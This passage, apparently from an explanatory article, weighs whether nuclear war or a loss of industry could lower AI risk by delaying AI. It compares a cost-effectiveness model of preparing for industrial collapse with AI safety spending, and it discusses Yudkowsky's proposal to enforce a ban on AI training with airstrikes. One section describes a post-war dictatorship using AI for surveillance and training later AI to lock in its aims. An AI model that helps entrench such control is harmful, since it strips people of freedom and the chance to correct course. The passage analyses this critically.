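| Long-term potential lost as a result | 13% | 0.4% |
| Share of that loss prevented by preparation | 12% | 5% |
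| Cost of preparation | $30 million | $50 million |
| Years for which it stays useful | 25 | 20 |

Sandberg's 0.4% loss of potential is probably a slip in the paper, because his range for that input runs from only 0.001% to 0.1%.

The money would pay for detailed plans, tested instructions for making hand tools and growing food without industry, and a backup radio network. Ten large stations could transmit across oceans to 4,000 small receivers, each with its own power supply and a way to print messages. About 80% of the world's people could reach a receiver within a day without motor transport. The network would cost about $5 million.

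With the first set of inputs, preparing a year sooner for a loss of nearly all industry saves about 0.02% of humanity's long-term potential (0.3% × 16% × 40%). Preparing a year sooner for the smaller loss saves about 0.05%. The total of 0.07% matches the average that Denkenberger and colleagues report. Sandberg's inputs give about 0.00017%, roughly 400 times less.

The comparison with AI safety depends on how much has already been spent on preparation.

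| Money spent on preparation | Value compared with AI safety, first inputs | Confidence that it is better | Value compared with AI safety, Sandberg's inputs | Confidence that it is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 5,000 times | Over 99% | 20 times | 99% |
| Average over the whole budget | 100 times | 95% | 0.2 times | 76% |
| The last dollar | 20 times | 88% | 0.05 times | 50% |

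The values and confidence levels can favor different options. With Sandberg's inputs, AI safety has a higher average value because of a small chance that it does an enormous amount of good, but preparation can still do better in most of the random draws.

The next dollar spent on preparation is so cost-effective in these models mainly because so little had been spent before. Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that direct spending on preparation so far was under $100,000, compared with $3 billion for AI safety, and that each further dollar is worth less in proportion to the total already spent. To reverse the result for the next dollar, they had to set seven inputs in the first model, or four in Sandberg's, to pessimistic values at the same time. This is a fairly good case for a small amount of preparation, but a much weaker one for the full budget.

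The 16% figure is imprecise because participants chose from broad ranges, the highest being 10% to 100%. The researchers counted every answer in that range as 30%. About half the answers fell in that range, and those answers account for 15 of the 16 percentage points. If those participants had all meant 10%, the average would be about 6%, slightly below Sandberg's 7%, and if they had all meant 60%, it would be about 31%.

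The 13% figure is problematic for a different reason, because it comes from a survey that asked researchers about a 10% fall in food production, not a 10% loss of industry. Denkenberger and colleagues argue that the two could overlap, but about 70% of the benefit in the first model depends on using the food figure for industry.

Denkenberger works for ALLFED, which would be an obvious recipient of funding for this kind of preparation. The researchers acknowledge this and reply that two of the four have also published on AI safety and that they sought outside opinions. Sandberg's much lower figures are some evidence that the group did not choose inputs to suit ALLFED. But attendees of a talk about losing industry, at a conference where many already worry about existential risk, are not a neutral sample either.

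Denkenberger and colleagues adapted the AI inputs from a model that other researchers had built by 2017, before anyone had experience with today's AI systems or with safety work on them. Updating them could favour either side, because AI now seems closer but safety researchers also have real systems to study.

The model also leaves out catastrophes that block sunlight, so it doesn't cover a nuclear winter. It applies better to several high-altitude bursts that disable power grids but start few fires. A large nuclear war could destroy harvests as well as industry, which would probably do more long-run harm than the same loss of industry alone.

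The poll question covered the total loss of long-term potential, which could include worse values or a more dangerous path to AI after recovery. The 16% or 7% therefore shouldn't be used as u, the chance of no recovery, in the break-even formula. Doing so and then adding a separate AI risk would count some of the harm twice. Taken at face value, the results suggest that participants thought any benefit from delay would be smaller than the harm.

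### Worse values, and whether they would last

People who had fought over food might come to trust only their own group. They might accept a dictator who kept order and shared out what was left. If such a government later built advanced AI, it could use the AI to watch everyone and stop any opposition from forming. It could also train later AI systems to keep the same aims. Denkenberger and colleagues call this locking in bad values, and list it as one way a loss of industry could do permanent harm.

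They also give the main reply, which is that losing industrial civilization would delay AGI so much that the bad values might fade before anyone could make them permanent. If half of the remaining change in values wore off every 50 years, 93% of the original change would remain after five years, 25% after a century, and less than 2% after three centuries.

By this reasoning, the worst case would be a war that did great political damage but delayed AI by only a few years. The people who had fought the war would then build AI, perhaps while still under emergency rule. A longer delay would give their grandchildren time to change course, but it would require a deeper collapse or a deliberate decision to wait.

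However, values may not fade on their own. West Germany and Japan became stable democracies within about a decade of 1945, but they did so under occupation by countries whose institutions had survived. North Korea's government is still extremely repressive more than 70 years after the Korean War. Values could also change without returning to what they were. A society that lost its commitment to free speech after a war might, three centuries later, hold values that nobody today would recognise, and these could be better or worse.

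The direction of the first change is also uncertain. If survivors knew there was a workable way to feed everyone, they would have less reason to fight over food stocks and more reason to keep trading. Preparation could therefore protect values as well as lives. A permanent dictatorship could also arise without a war, so the right comparison is between its likelihood with and without the war.

A small permanent loss would greatly affect the break-even test. Suppose the recovered civilization would on average achieve 5% less of what humanity could have achieved, even if it avoided an AI catastrophe. With a at 10% and u at 5%, the war would improve the expected future only if AI risk fell below about 0.3%.

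### Accepting a risk of war

Some people who want to delay AI would accept a risk of nuclear war to do so. Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an essay in *TIME*, called for an international ban on large AI training runs, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centres that violated it. It ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and said that allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

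Vice covered the essay under the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, which could suggest that Yudkowsky wanted such a war. He later wrote on Twitter that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons and still supported the taboo against using them first. He meant that countries should be ready to destroy a dangerous data centre by conventional means even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons. He wanted them to say so in advance, because a rival who expected them to back down might start a war by mistake. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent for attacking a country that had not agreed to the rules. He also said he didn't expect governments to adopt the plan.

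If only long-run risk counts, accepting some danger of nuclear war can be justified. Suppose an airstrike has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, and the war has a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The strike then adds half a percentage point of existential risk, so it would have to lower the risk from AI by more than that. If only people alive today count, the strike would have to achieve more. A 10% chance of a war that kills four billion people means 400 million deaths on average, as many as a five-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction.

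Whether a strike is justified depends on how dangerous the training run is and how well the strike would work. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought nearly everyone would reject Yudkowsky's proposals if AI risk were about 1% and would want AI banned if it were above 50%. But even a high risk wouldn't justify a strike that gained only a few months' delay.

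Another critic called the plan nuclear blackmail. He argued that if China threatened to bomb the United States unless it closed OpenAI, the United States would almost certainly refuse, because giving in would invite more demands. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had proposed a treaty, not an ultimatum from one country. The reply is fair, but the critic's example still applies to a nuclear power that refuses to join. That country might doubt that its rivals would risk a nuclear war over a data centre, and they might then have to either back down or take that risk.

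*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), objects more generally to comparing AI with a sudden nuclear attack. It warns that the comparison encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that drove some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race. It was responding to a 2023 statement by AI researchers and executives, not to Yudkowsky, but the warning applies to his ranking too. Governments that see every large training run as a threat to human survival will find it hard to accept a compromise, even one that would lower the risk.

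Accepting a risk of war is different from wanting one. A government that orders a strike on a data centre to stop a training run does best if nobody retaliates. Someone who hopes for a nuclear war because it would delay AI is relying on the destruction to cause the delay, and so treats the deaths of millions or billions of people as a means to an end. Many moral traditions forbid this even when the expected results are good, because the victims have not agreed to die for other people's future.

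Even someone who judges actions only by their results would have good reason to reject a plan to delay AI through nuclear war. The deaths would be nearly certain, while the benefit would depend on how society recovered and how survivors built AI decades later, which can only be guessed at. Governments can also slow AI without a war by limiting the supply of advanced chips or agreeing to inspect large data centres. Those measures might fail, but they would not kill the researchers and inspectors whose work gives a delay most of its value.
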